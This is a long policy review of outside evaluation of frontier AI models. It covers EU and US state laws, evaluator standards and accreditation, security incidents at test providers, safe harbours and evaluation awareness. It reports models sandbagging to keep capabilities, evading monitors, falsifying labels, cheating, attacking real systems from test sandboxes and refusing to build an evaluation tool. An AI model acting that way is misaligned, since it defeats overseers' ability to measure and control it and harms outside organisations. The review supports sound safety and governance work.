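If the company skipped the Illinois audit, it would face a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.005% of its revenue. If it refused to give the Commission access to the new model, the fine could reach 3% of its revenue, or about $600 million.

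None of these requirements guarantees that anyone outside the company will test the stronger internal model. The Illinois auditor would check whether the company followed its own procedures for that model, which is useful if the procedures are good. The public would still depend on an arrangement like METR's at Anthropic to learn what the model could do, or whether it had tried to evade monitoring.

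### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who must undergo outside assessment | Assessor and subject | Access | Who sees the result | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, if the Commission decides to evaluate | AI Office or independent experts it appoints; compliance or systemic risk | API or other technical means, including source code | Commission | Required changes, restriction or recall; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
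| EU Code of Practice | Signatories releasing models with systemic risk, with two exceptions | Qualified evaluators chosen by the developer; each systemic risk | "Adequate" access, information and time | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Weaker evidence of compliance with the Act; possible action by the Commission |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, annually from 2028 | Auditor chosen by the developer; compliance with section 10 | All materials reasonably necessary | Developer; redacted report for the state and public | No automatic penalty for a bad report; up to $1 million, then $3 million, for violations |
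| California SB 813 | Nobody | Designated organisations, if a company hires one | Law sets no level | No duty to publish findings | Auditor can lose its designation |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody; auditors must register from 2029 | Registered auditors; controls needed to comply with state law | Law sets no level, but the report must describe gaps | Audited company | Auditor can lose its registration |
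| California SB 53 | Nobody | Developer discloses any use of outside evaluators | None guaranteed | Public sees the disclosure | Civil penalties for failing to disclose |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | Disclosure law similar to SB 53 | None guaranteed | Public sees the disclosure | Civil penalties for failing to disclose |
| White House Accord | Six signatories, by voluntary promise | External auditor or evaluator | No guarantee of deep access | No guaranteed right to publish | No legal penalty |
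| Great American AI Act (draft) | Large frontier developers, if Congress passes it | Federally licensed verification organisations | Not yet law | Not yet law | Not yet law |

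## Standards, security and legal protection for evaluators

Almost nobody inspects evaluators' work. California's registry of AI auditors doesn't have to open until 2029 and probably won't cover tests of models. For now, the main checks on evaluators are standards that they or the developers wrote, the contracts they sign, and readers who notice mistakes in their reports. The need for stronger checks became clearer in the summer of 2026, when models broke into real organisations' systems during tests run by outside evaluators.

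### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations. Transluce's event page, *AI Evaluator Forum*, announces the forum's public launch in San Diego and the release there of a new standard, presumably AEF-1. The speakers included staff of METR, AVERI, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, which doesn't by itself show that those organisations have adopted the standard. SecureBio has made the clearest public commitment to it. It says that it helped to develop AEF-1 as a member of the forum and follows it in every assessment.

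SecureBio describes five parts of AEF-1: sufficient access and resources, few conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information. To get sufficient access, SecureBio asks the developer for a version of the model close to the one it will release, and another without safety training or filters. Its reports state which versions it had and disclose if its access was inadequate. Developers see the reports in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a result because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

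An evaluator that always got these terms would avoid many of the problems that METR and Apollo have had. But SecureBio doesn't always get them. For example, it went ahead with its four-day test of GPT-6 Astra and disclosed that it had too little time. At least as SecureBio applies it, AEF-1 therefore works more as a duty to disclose shortfalls than as a minimum standard.

The forum's members could try to make the standard a minimum by agreeing to refuse any evaluation that fell short of it. There are so few qualified evaluators that a joint refusal would put real pressure on a developer. But some models would then be released with no outside testing, and four days of testing by biosecurity specialists is probably better than none.

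SecureBio also has its own practices that help expose errors in its tests. It keeps some tasks entirely private and compares models' scores on these with their scores on tasks it has shared. If a model got 80% on the shared tasks and 55% on equally hard private ones, the shared tasks would probably have leaked into its training data. SecureBio gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't train a model to pass particular tasks, and it publishes corrections to its reports. However, SecureBio reports on its own compliance with these practices, much as developers do with their safety policies.

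### Standards written by developers

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026) is mostly about how to make a test result meaningful. OpenAI wants evaluators to state whether they are measuring the most a model can do, comparing several models, or testing safeguards, because each needs a different set-up. Results depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps. In one UK AISI cyber test, letting the model process ten times as much text raised performance by up to 59%, so a test at the lower limit would have underestimated the model. Performance was still rising at the highest limit tested.

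OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If an agent completes an attack in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $30, the attacker can expect to pay about $1,500 per success. That might be cheap for a criminal gang, even though a 2% success rate sounds reassuring.

The playbook lists faults evaluators should look for in their results, including cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. METR estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but at about 6 hours after excluding successes that came from cheating. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if high scores might lead to restrictions on it. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test.

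This is good advice, and some of it is against OpenAI's immediate interest, since stronger tests can make its models look more dangerous. But OpenAI also has a product to promote in Codex, its own agent software. It asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, and suggests Codex as a possible common harness for comparing different companies' models. The baseline test makes sense because many customers will use Codex, but using it for comparisons is more questionable because OpenAI's models may be better adapted to it than rival models are.

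OpenAI's playbook sets no terms for who pays evaluators, what conflicts of interest they may have, or who approves publication. An evaluation could follow all of its advice even if OpenAI had paid for the work and could veto the report. An evaluator with all the independence that AEF-1 calls for could still use a harness that hid half of the model's ability, so the two documents are more useful together.

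Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, describes how the forum's member companies use outside assessors. It gives three purposes:

- confirming the developer's own work, for example by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods
- testing its claims with different methods
- supplying expertise or staff that it lacks

METR's gpt-oss review served the first purpose, and its time-horizon tests serve the second. The distinction is helpful because a company can temporarily hire extra biologists without having its safety claims checked.

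The Frontier Model Forum's report leaves most of the important choices to developers. Developers "may engage" assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, and a narrow check may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. But the developer usually decides how far the model is from that threshold. The forum says the report describes its members' practices rather than prescribing standards, so a company can't really breach it.

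Developers are also helping to write more formal criteria. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the company's part in founding the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into specifications that third parties can check. A network of nine countries and the EU has also published best practice for outside evaluators, to support "trusted adoption" of AI (NAAIMES, 2026). Developers should have a say in the criteria because they know their systems well, but evaluators with no stake in selling AI need enough votes to stop developers from making the criteria easy to meet.

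### Accreditation and an auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues, who also devised the AI Assurance Levels, want the evaluation field to set up an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with tiered certificates and specialty endorsements. The endorsements would suit the field, because an organisation can be expert in biology and know little about monitoring agents. They would also show a developer's customers whether the auditor was qualified for the work it did.

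Brundage and colleagues also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and government would give final approval to its standards, which would give it legitimacy. They hope a body outside government could keep up with the private sector. Until it exists, they want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of auditors' quality.

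Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. An accounting firm must register with the board before it can audit US public companies. The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least every three years. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits, read the working papers, question the staff and examine the firm's quality controls. They publish part of their findings, but criticism of quality controls stays private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. The board can fine a firm, bar individual auditors or revoke a firm's registration. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, approves the board's rules and can review its penalties.

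American companies still pay their own auditors, so the board shows how inspection can restrain that conflict of interest where nobody is willing to remove it. An inspector of AI evaluators could use the same methods to check whether an evaluator had tested the version of the model named in its report, read enough transcripts to find cheating, and disclosed the developer's redactions. The inspector would need the right to see the developer's secrets in the evaluator's files, which most current contracts probably wouldn't allow.

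The comparison is weaker on penalties. An accounting firm that lost its registration could no longer audit public companies, because the law requires them to use a registered auditor. But if METR lost a voluntary accreditation, Anthropic could keep working with it. Even if the law required accredited evaluators, the overseer might hesitate to remove one of the few that could do the work. Fines and public criticism would be easier to use.

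Accountants also work to detailed rules that an inspector can apply. Evaluators have no comparable rules on how many transcripts to read or how strong the evidence must be before they conclude that a model is unlikely to deceive people. An overseer set up now would have to write many of its standards while enforcing them. It could sensibly start with the areas that are already fairly settled, such as disclosure, conflicts of interest and information security. Many of the people best qualified to write the rest, including several of the paper's authors, work for evaluators and would be writing the rules for their own inspections.

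### Tests that reached real systems

Cyber tests of AI agents can break into another company's database, which an accountant's audit is unlikely to do. Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv, builds simulated networks in which developers' models attempt cyberattacks. It ran the environments involved in incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed separately, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*.

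OpenAI (2026) reported in August that, in its case, Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The fictional target in one test had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real site. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that most runs stayed inside the simulation and that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. That is consistent with Anthropic's first search, which found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*.

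Events this rare are hard to find by reading transcripts, since even a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. Irregular adds that the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity, so ordinary monitoring tools flag nearly everything. If a test is supposed to be sealed off, a simpler alarm can flag any connection to an outside address, because such a connection is a fault whatever the model is doing with it.

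#### Who was to blame

OpenAI attributed its case to the misconfigured environment and said that the model appeared to have mistaken the site for part of the exercise. Irregular blamed "human oversight" for the matching name and thought the incident showed nothing notable about any particular model. Both companies had an interest in that conclusion, since OpenAI sells the models and Irregular works for the developers. Anthropic later said its own models had been reckless, which makes the conclusion less convincing. The faulty set-up explains how a model could reach a real company, but not why it carried on despite signs that the company was real.

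Irregular also described its customers' disclosures as one underlying issue and did not say how many incidents there were. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objected that a shared cause doesn't make several break-ins a single incident. He also noticed that Irregular had hinted at three explanations for the matching name: its staff had made a mistake, the real domain was obscure, or someone might register a domain after the test was written. Irregular's plan to keep rechecking names would directly address only the third.

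The Record contrasts this with UK AISI's report on its own cyber tests, which named the models, counted the unauthorised actions and gave the times of detection. UK AISI had made a different mistake. According to OpenAI, it deliberately gave the agents internet access but didn't tell them explicitly what they could do with it. The tests began on 25 July, and monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff contained the activity within about an hour, which is a respectable response, though the agents had been at work for up to three days.

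#### What changed

Irregular disabled the affected test, expanded its manual review of models' actions and set up a team to challenge its own security assumptions. It plans to agree each test's set-up with customers in writing and has promised a white paper on safe testing. Woodward's complaint that outsiders can't verify any of this seems fair, because Irregular gave no deadlines or measures of success.

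OpenAI said it would review how it and its outside evaluators agree on internet access, isolation, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that contracts also cover faults discovered later. If an evaluator learns in October that a test environment was faulty in July, it should be able to tell each customer whether any of that customer's runs used the environment. This would be particularly useful with a company like Irregular, where a single faulty scenario affected several developers.

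On 16 October three US government bodies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. One was NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently the new name of US CAISI. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that organisations should expect agents to find misconfigurations, restrict their network access to approved addresses, and be able to stop them quickly. The practices also cover near misses and recommend independent external auditors. An evaluator that followed them would have been much less likely to have Irregular's problem.

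### METR's own security

Evaluators are also targets for theft, because they hold developers' secrets and sometimes have access to models without safeguards. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (February 2026) describes its precautions. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers working on an unreleased model can see its answers, and even among themselves they call it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips.

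METR's rules restrict what staff can say as well as what they can see. Outside official communications, staff should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company has a model close to a certain ability, because listeners might take them as inside knowledge. These precautions are sensible for an organisation that works with competing developers, but restricting access also means that fewer colleagues can check an evaluation for mistakes before METR publishes it.

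METR had two security incidents within three months of describing these measures, as METR (2026) disclosed in August. In March an attacker stole a key to publicly available models from a server that a researcher had set up outside METR's systems. A bug had silently switched off the server's login check. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 of computing credits, 50% more than METR and Redwood used for the whole Hugging Face inquiry. METR took so long to notice partly because its evaluations normally use huge amounts of computing and the credits were free, with no spending limit.

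In May hackers systematically probed METR's public systems, perhaps seeking access to frontier models. Around the same time METR accidentally exposed a way to query unpublished evaluation data. The database wasn't supposed to contain data from sensitive models, but some had got into it by mistake. An independent security researcher found the fault and reported it, and METR paid a reward. METR believes that the hackers never discovered the fault, and that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident.

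METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and added alerts for unusual spending. It had already earned a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside firm checks whether security controls are well designed on a particular date. A Type II examination, which tests whether the controls work over a period of months, would be more reassuring now. An accreditation body could reasonably require any evaluator that handles unreleased models to undergo one.

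METR deserves credit for publishing embarrassing details, including that it had put the faulty system back online after a few days without noticing the bug. Before publishing, it showed the account to several AI companies and made minor wording changes. METR also said that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, and promised a fuller update soon. As of 23 November, there was no such update on METR's list of updates, which is incomplete.

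### Legal protection for good-faith testing

Companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to get round a model's safeguards, so a tester who does this without an agreement with the developer may lose the account they need to finish the study. The legal risks are less clear but more frightening. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act both make it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and the US law also allows some victims to sue. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But companies can still sue, and a study of whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice may not count as security research.

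Adan and colleagues trace the calls for a safe harbour to these two risks, lost access and legal threats, and cite a 2024 proposal by Shayne Longpre and colleagues. Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing what they find (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts (a technical one). Researchers need both promises, because a company that has promised not to sue can still end a study by closing an account.

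The EU Code of Practice has since adopted much of this idea. Its signatories promise not to retaliate, in court or by technical means, against the independent evaluators to whom they give access after a model's release. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. This is progress, but the promise doesn't bind companies that haven't signed or protect researchers whom a signatory hasn't accepted as evaluators. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still listed safe harbours among the things to be done.

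Evaluators who work under contract can negotiate their own protection. Charnock and colleagues recommend that every agreement for an embedded assessment cover legal protections and a safe harbour, along with access, security and independence. Such a clause can settle matters between the evaluator and the developer, but it can't authorise either of them to access a third party's computers.

#### The people whose systems were attacked

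The companies that Irregular's tests reached had not agreed to them. SC Media reports that two of the organisations Anthropic managed to contact about its incidents hadn't noticed the intrusion. The Record notes that the incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws, and that neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they had informed regulators. It also criticised Irregular for not saying whether it had told the affected companies. Irregular does say in its post that they were notified, but not when.

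The new federal practices don't do much for these companies either. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga points out that the guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. By his count, about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. He sells security services, so he has an interest in the problem seeming large, and many of those incidents didn't involve an outside evaluator. But his basic objection is sound, because someone whose database an agent has copied needs to know quickly and may need compensation.

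A badly written safe harbour could make this worse. Suppose a faulty test causes $2 million of damage to a small business. If the law protected evaluators acting in good faith from all claims, and the developer could show that the evaluator was responsible for the test environment, the business might have nobody to sue. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours that avoid such a "liability gap" and protect only auditors who follow established best practice.

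That condition helps, but an evaluator can follow best practice and still cause damage, especially while best practice for testing agents is so new. Limiting what the protection covers would be better. A developer can safely give up its own right to sue or close accounts, since it is taking the risk. Prosecutors can decline to charge a tester who honestly believed a network was sealed. Neither step has to affect an outsider's claim for damage.

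If those claims stay in place, one serious accident could bankrupt a small nonprofit evaluator, and some evaluators might stop running cyber tests. Insurance would spread the cost, if insurers were willing to sell it. Developers could also agree to cover damage to outsiders from tests of their models, which seems fair when they commission the test and benefit from the result. They would then have a financial reason to check an evaluator's network settings before sending it a model that can hack.

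## What evaluators cannot establish, and how few they are

Legal protection and insurance would let evaluators run more tests, but some important questions would stay open no matter how many they ran. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes problems that persist because scientists haven't agreed on an answer from problems where people agree on what to do but do it badly. SecureBio's four-day test of GPT-6 Astra is an example of the second kind. It fell short of a known standard, and OpenAI could have fixed that by allowing 20 days. But nobody yet knows how to show that a capable model will never deceive its operators, so even an evaluator with the weights, the training data and a year to study them would lack a method.

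### Why a clean result is weak evidence

An evaluator who sees a model write working attack code once knows that it can, but after a hundred failures the evaluator still has to work out whether the model lacks the ability or the test failed to bring it out. Even if the test was good, users may later find a prompt or tool that works better.

Full access to a model doesn't guarantee a good test. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, Anthropic tested whether the model could take a harmful action so rarely that pre-release testing would miss it, yet still succeed in real use. Anthropic concluded that the test had clearly failed to bring out the model's full ability, and it had no other test ready. Anthropic already had the weights and the people who built the model, so more access would probably not have helped an outside evaluator much.

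A model may also fail on purpose. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes deliberately underperformed to keep its capabilities and pursue a longer-term goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when OpenAI prompted it to, could underperform strategically and evade monitors built to detect this. The result doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted, but it still makes a low score harder to trust. Deeper access would ease this problem by letting an evaluator retrain the model.

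### From the test to real use

Small changes to a scenario can greatly change how a model behaves. UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation, and the model sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to get malicious code into open-source projects. According to OpenAI, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The rate in real use depends partly on how carefully customers write their instructions, so neither figure is the rate to expect there.

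Access to developers' records of real use would help evaluators choose realistic scenarios and close some of this gap. But people will use a new model for things they never tried with the last one. UK AISI also warned, in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it. It would be very hard to design a test that reliably caught such a model.

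Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative about untested situations. He still sees some value in evaluation, and thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they aren't pursuing some very long-term goal beyond it. METR had reached a similar view in its Frontier Risk Report.

#### Groups of agents

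Groups of agents are even harder to assess. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation to the result.

Suppose an agent finds a way round a security barrier once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who tests the agent on its own 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no successful attempt. If 1,200 agents each make one attempt, roughly the number that shared a message board before the Hugging Face attack, there is about an 11% chance that at least one succeeds. If the agents can exchange messages, the one that succeeds can tell all the others how to do it.

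Such a run is closer to a single trial of the whole group than to 1,200 separate trials, because the agents copy one another. Repeating it often enough to estimate a rate would be very expensive. Even with free computing power, no evaluator could test more than a fraction of the ways the agents might influence each other, since 1,200 agents form about 719,000 pairs.

### Evaluation awareness

Models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, then asked 12 models which were which. Scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The newest models tested from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

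This ability is hard to measure well. A question that works for one model can do little better than chance with another, so Li and colleagues chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20. All the models tended to judge transcripts written by Claude as more like real use. A comparison that doesn't correct for this could rank the models in the wrong order.

Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked probably won't recognise one unprompted. That assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has verified.

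Even imperfect recognition could badly distort a test. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 80% of tests and 20% of real uses, which would roughly fit a score of 0.89. It could then misbehave in only 20% of tests but 80% of real uses, so the tests would show a quarter of the true rate of misbehaviour. If it recognised 99% of tests and suspected only 1% of real uses, they would show about a hundredth of that rate.

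Studies conflict on whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing a model's written reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and a later one, on models with public weights, in which similar changes had little or no effect on the answers. Other work, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), suggests that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high recognition score is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the test results are wrong.

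A model might even behave worse in a test because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. Astra often considered whether UK AISI's hacking environment was a simulation. If it attacked outside targets only when it correctly recognised a simulation, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. UK AISI couldn't tell whether this was the case. It pointed out that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had exceeded their instructions after wrongly claiming that parts of the environment were simulated.

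#### Apollo's inconclusive tests in 2026

Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model too often recognised that it was being tested. Apollo received one early version on 24 January and another two days later. According to a summary Apollo co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model's reasoning frequently mentioned that it was in an evaluation. Apollo thought it would need substantial further experiments to learn much, and expected these to take a long time to develop. It said its tests should count neither for nor against the model's alignment.

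Anthropic's own investigation found that Opus 4.6 often recognised that it was being tested without saying so. Anthropic also asked the model to build a tool that would make test prompts harder to recognise. The model refused, partly on the odd grounds that the tool would undermine safety evaluations.

In September Apollo told OpenAI that the low rates of misbehaviour it had found in GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. One reason for Apollo's caution was that it had only three days with a near-final version, and could see the chain of thought for only two of them. The other was that, across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum,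 compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting.

The test awareness that Astra put into words can't explain the whole improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if Astra mentioned a test in 41% of the labelling runs and behaved well in all of them, the 17 cases would have come from the other 5,900 or so runs, a rate of 0.3%, still far below 36%. But Astra may also have recognised tests without saying so. Transformer notes that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models did, so the true rate of recognition could be higher. The improvement may well be real, but Apollo was right not to rely on it.

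More time would have let Apollo build more convincing scenarios. Access to the model's internals might also help. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how researchers trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved as it did with real users. It isn't clear how well this would work on a frontier model that had learned the habit by itself. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching.

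### Staff and workload

METR has about 35 employees, and six of them, about a sixth, are at Anthropic. Apollo has committed six people to OpenAI but doesn't publish a staff total. UK AISI has roughly 100 employees.

The companies produce far more evidence than teams of this size can read. When Anthropic first looked for cases of its models attacking outsiders, it searched about 141,000 transcripts. Six people who each read 100 a day would need 235 working days to read them all. At the same rate, the 481 million transcripts in its wider search would take more than 3,000 years. Evaluators therefore have to use AI for much of the reading, or take samples.

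Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He offered no data. He is right that six people would have to leave a lot unread, but an auditor can find serious faults without reading everything.

Money is no longer METR's most obvious constraint after its recent fundraising. But evaluators can still find it hard to hire, because their conflict-of-interest rules, though worthwhile, exclude some people with the right experience, and AI companies can usually pay researchers more.

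Short notice makes the shortage worse. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a pre-release test. A small organisation then has to take people off other projects or turn the work down.

### Which countries can run their own tests

Joint projects between countries can make the ability to evaluate AI look more widespread than it is. Adan and colleagues distinguish between deciding what to test, and how, and controlling the computing power, data, money and model access that the test needs. They examined 12 African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. African teams controlled both the design and the resources in only two, one by Sunbird AI in Uganda and a South African language project called SAfriSenti. These were also the only two they rated as highly independent. Teams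 that designed their own tests but depended on others' resources were at best partly independent.

The result follows partly from the definitions, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, but the projects also face practical difficulties. IrokoBench, a benchmark for African languages, had to combine resources from five short-term sources. None of the 12 projects reported having dedicated computing power, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years.

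Computing power isn't always the obstacle. A Spanish-led study of AI for fetal ultrasound used scans from hospitals in five African countries and needed only one consumer-grade graphics card. African clinicians and researchers were credited with collecting the images, but not with designing the study or analysing the results.

Adan and colleagues found a similar division of work in three joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya and Canada had no documented role in running models in any of the tests, so national wealth can't fully explain the division. Published records can't show whether either country chose its role. The researchers also didn't count staff, so the study doesn't show how many evaluators each country has.

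This division of work can affect the results. In the 2025 test of AI agents, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, and Kenya's tasks were scored with tools that others had built. Giving Kiswahili speakers more control over the scoring might fix errors in scoring Kiswahili, which better access to models would not do.

### The case against relying on evaluators

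Some people who worry that AI could cause human extinction think evaluators do more harm than good. They argue that finding a dangerous ability reduces risk only if someone is then required to stop, and that usually nobody is. In their view, the developer can meanwhile say that outside experts tested its model, politicians feel less need for a binding law, and people who might have campaigned for one write tests instead.

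The critics also think evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong party. In their view, a developer should have to show that its work is safe before continuing, since experts can't agree on whether advanced AI will be safe. Instead, development continues unless an evaluator can show that a particular model is dangerous.

The record largely supports the claim that evaluators lack power. They can't stop a release themselves, and there appears to be no public case of an authority blocking a model because of something METR or Apollo found.

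The criticism about the burden of proof is also fairly strong. Apollo couldn't draw a conclusion about the alignment of Opus 4.6 or Astra, and both models went on sale. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an essay, criticises Anthropic for treating the Opus 4.6 result as a footnote when it should have been an alarm. Both companies had other evidence, including their own tests and UK AISI's. But if developers had to prove safety, an inconclusive outside test would have made release harder to justify. The same issue arose when METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research despite finding the company's evidence inadequate.

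It is less clear whether evaluators lend companies undeserved credibility. People read too much into the 2023 tests of GPT-4, and METR had to explain that the tests weren't an audit. OpenAI launched Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", as Transformer reports, although its system card contained Apollo's warning. But outside evaluators' results also help critics. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* uses findings by UK AISI and Apollo to dispute the company's account. Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of what its alignment tests couldn't show, though it didn't say this was because of criticism.

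The claim that evaluators delay binding rules is the hardest to test. NPR reported that the White House Accord, in which companies promised to use outside evaluators, was a sign that the government would not regulate for now. That fits the claim, but the administration might have chosen not to regulate even without the accord. The EU and Illinois have adopted binding rules that give outside assessors a role, so voluntary evaluation hasn't prevented such rules everywhere.

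Defenders reply that lawmakers can't easily require tests that nobody knows how to run. US drug regulation partly supports this. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required manufacturers to prove that new drugs worked, and it could have the evidence reviewed by an agency that already reviewed drug safety. But it still took a law to put the burden of proof on manufacturers.

Evaluators such as METR and Apollo have also advised governments. This makes it plausible that their evidence influenced the rules, but it doesn't show that any law passed because of a particular finding.

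The evidence that evaluators expose problems is better. The Hugging Face investigators corrected OpenAI's explanation of why its agents attacked, and Anthropic discovered a fourth break-in while gathering transcripts for METR. Both companies had agreed to the inquiries, so neither case rebuts the criticism that evaluators depend on companies' consent.

Whether evaluation has drawn effort away from campaigning for laws depends on what its staff and donors would have done otherwise. Someone good at building hacking tests wouldn't necessarily have been a good lobbyist. The critics have a stronger case about money, because a donor can fund a campaign as easily as a test, but there is little evidence about where METR's donations would otherwise have gone.
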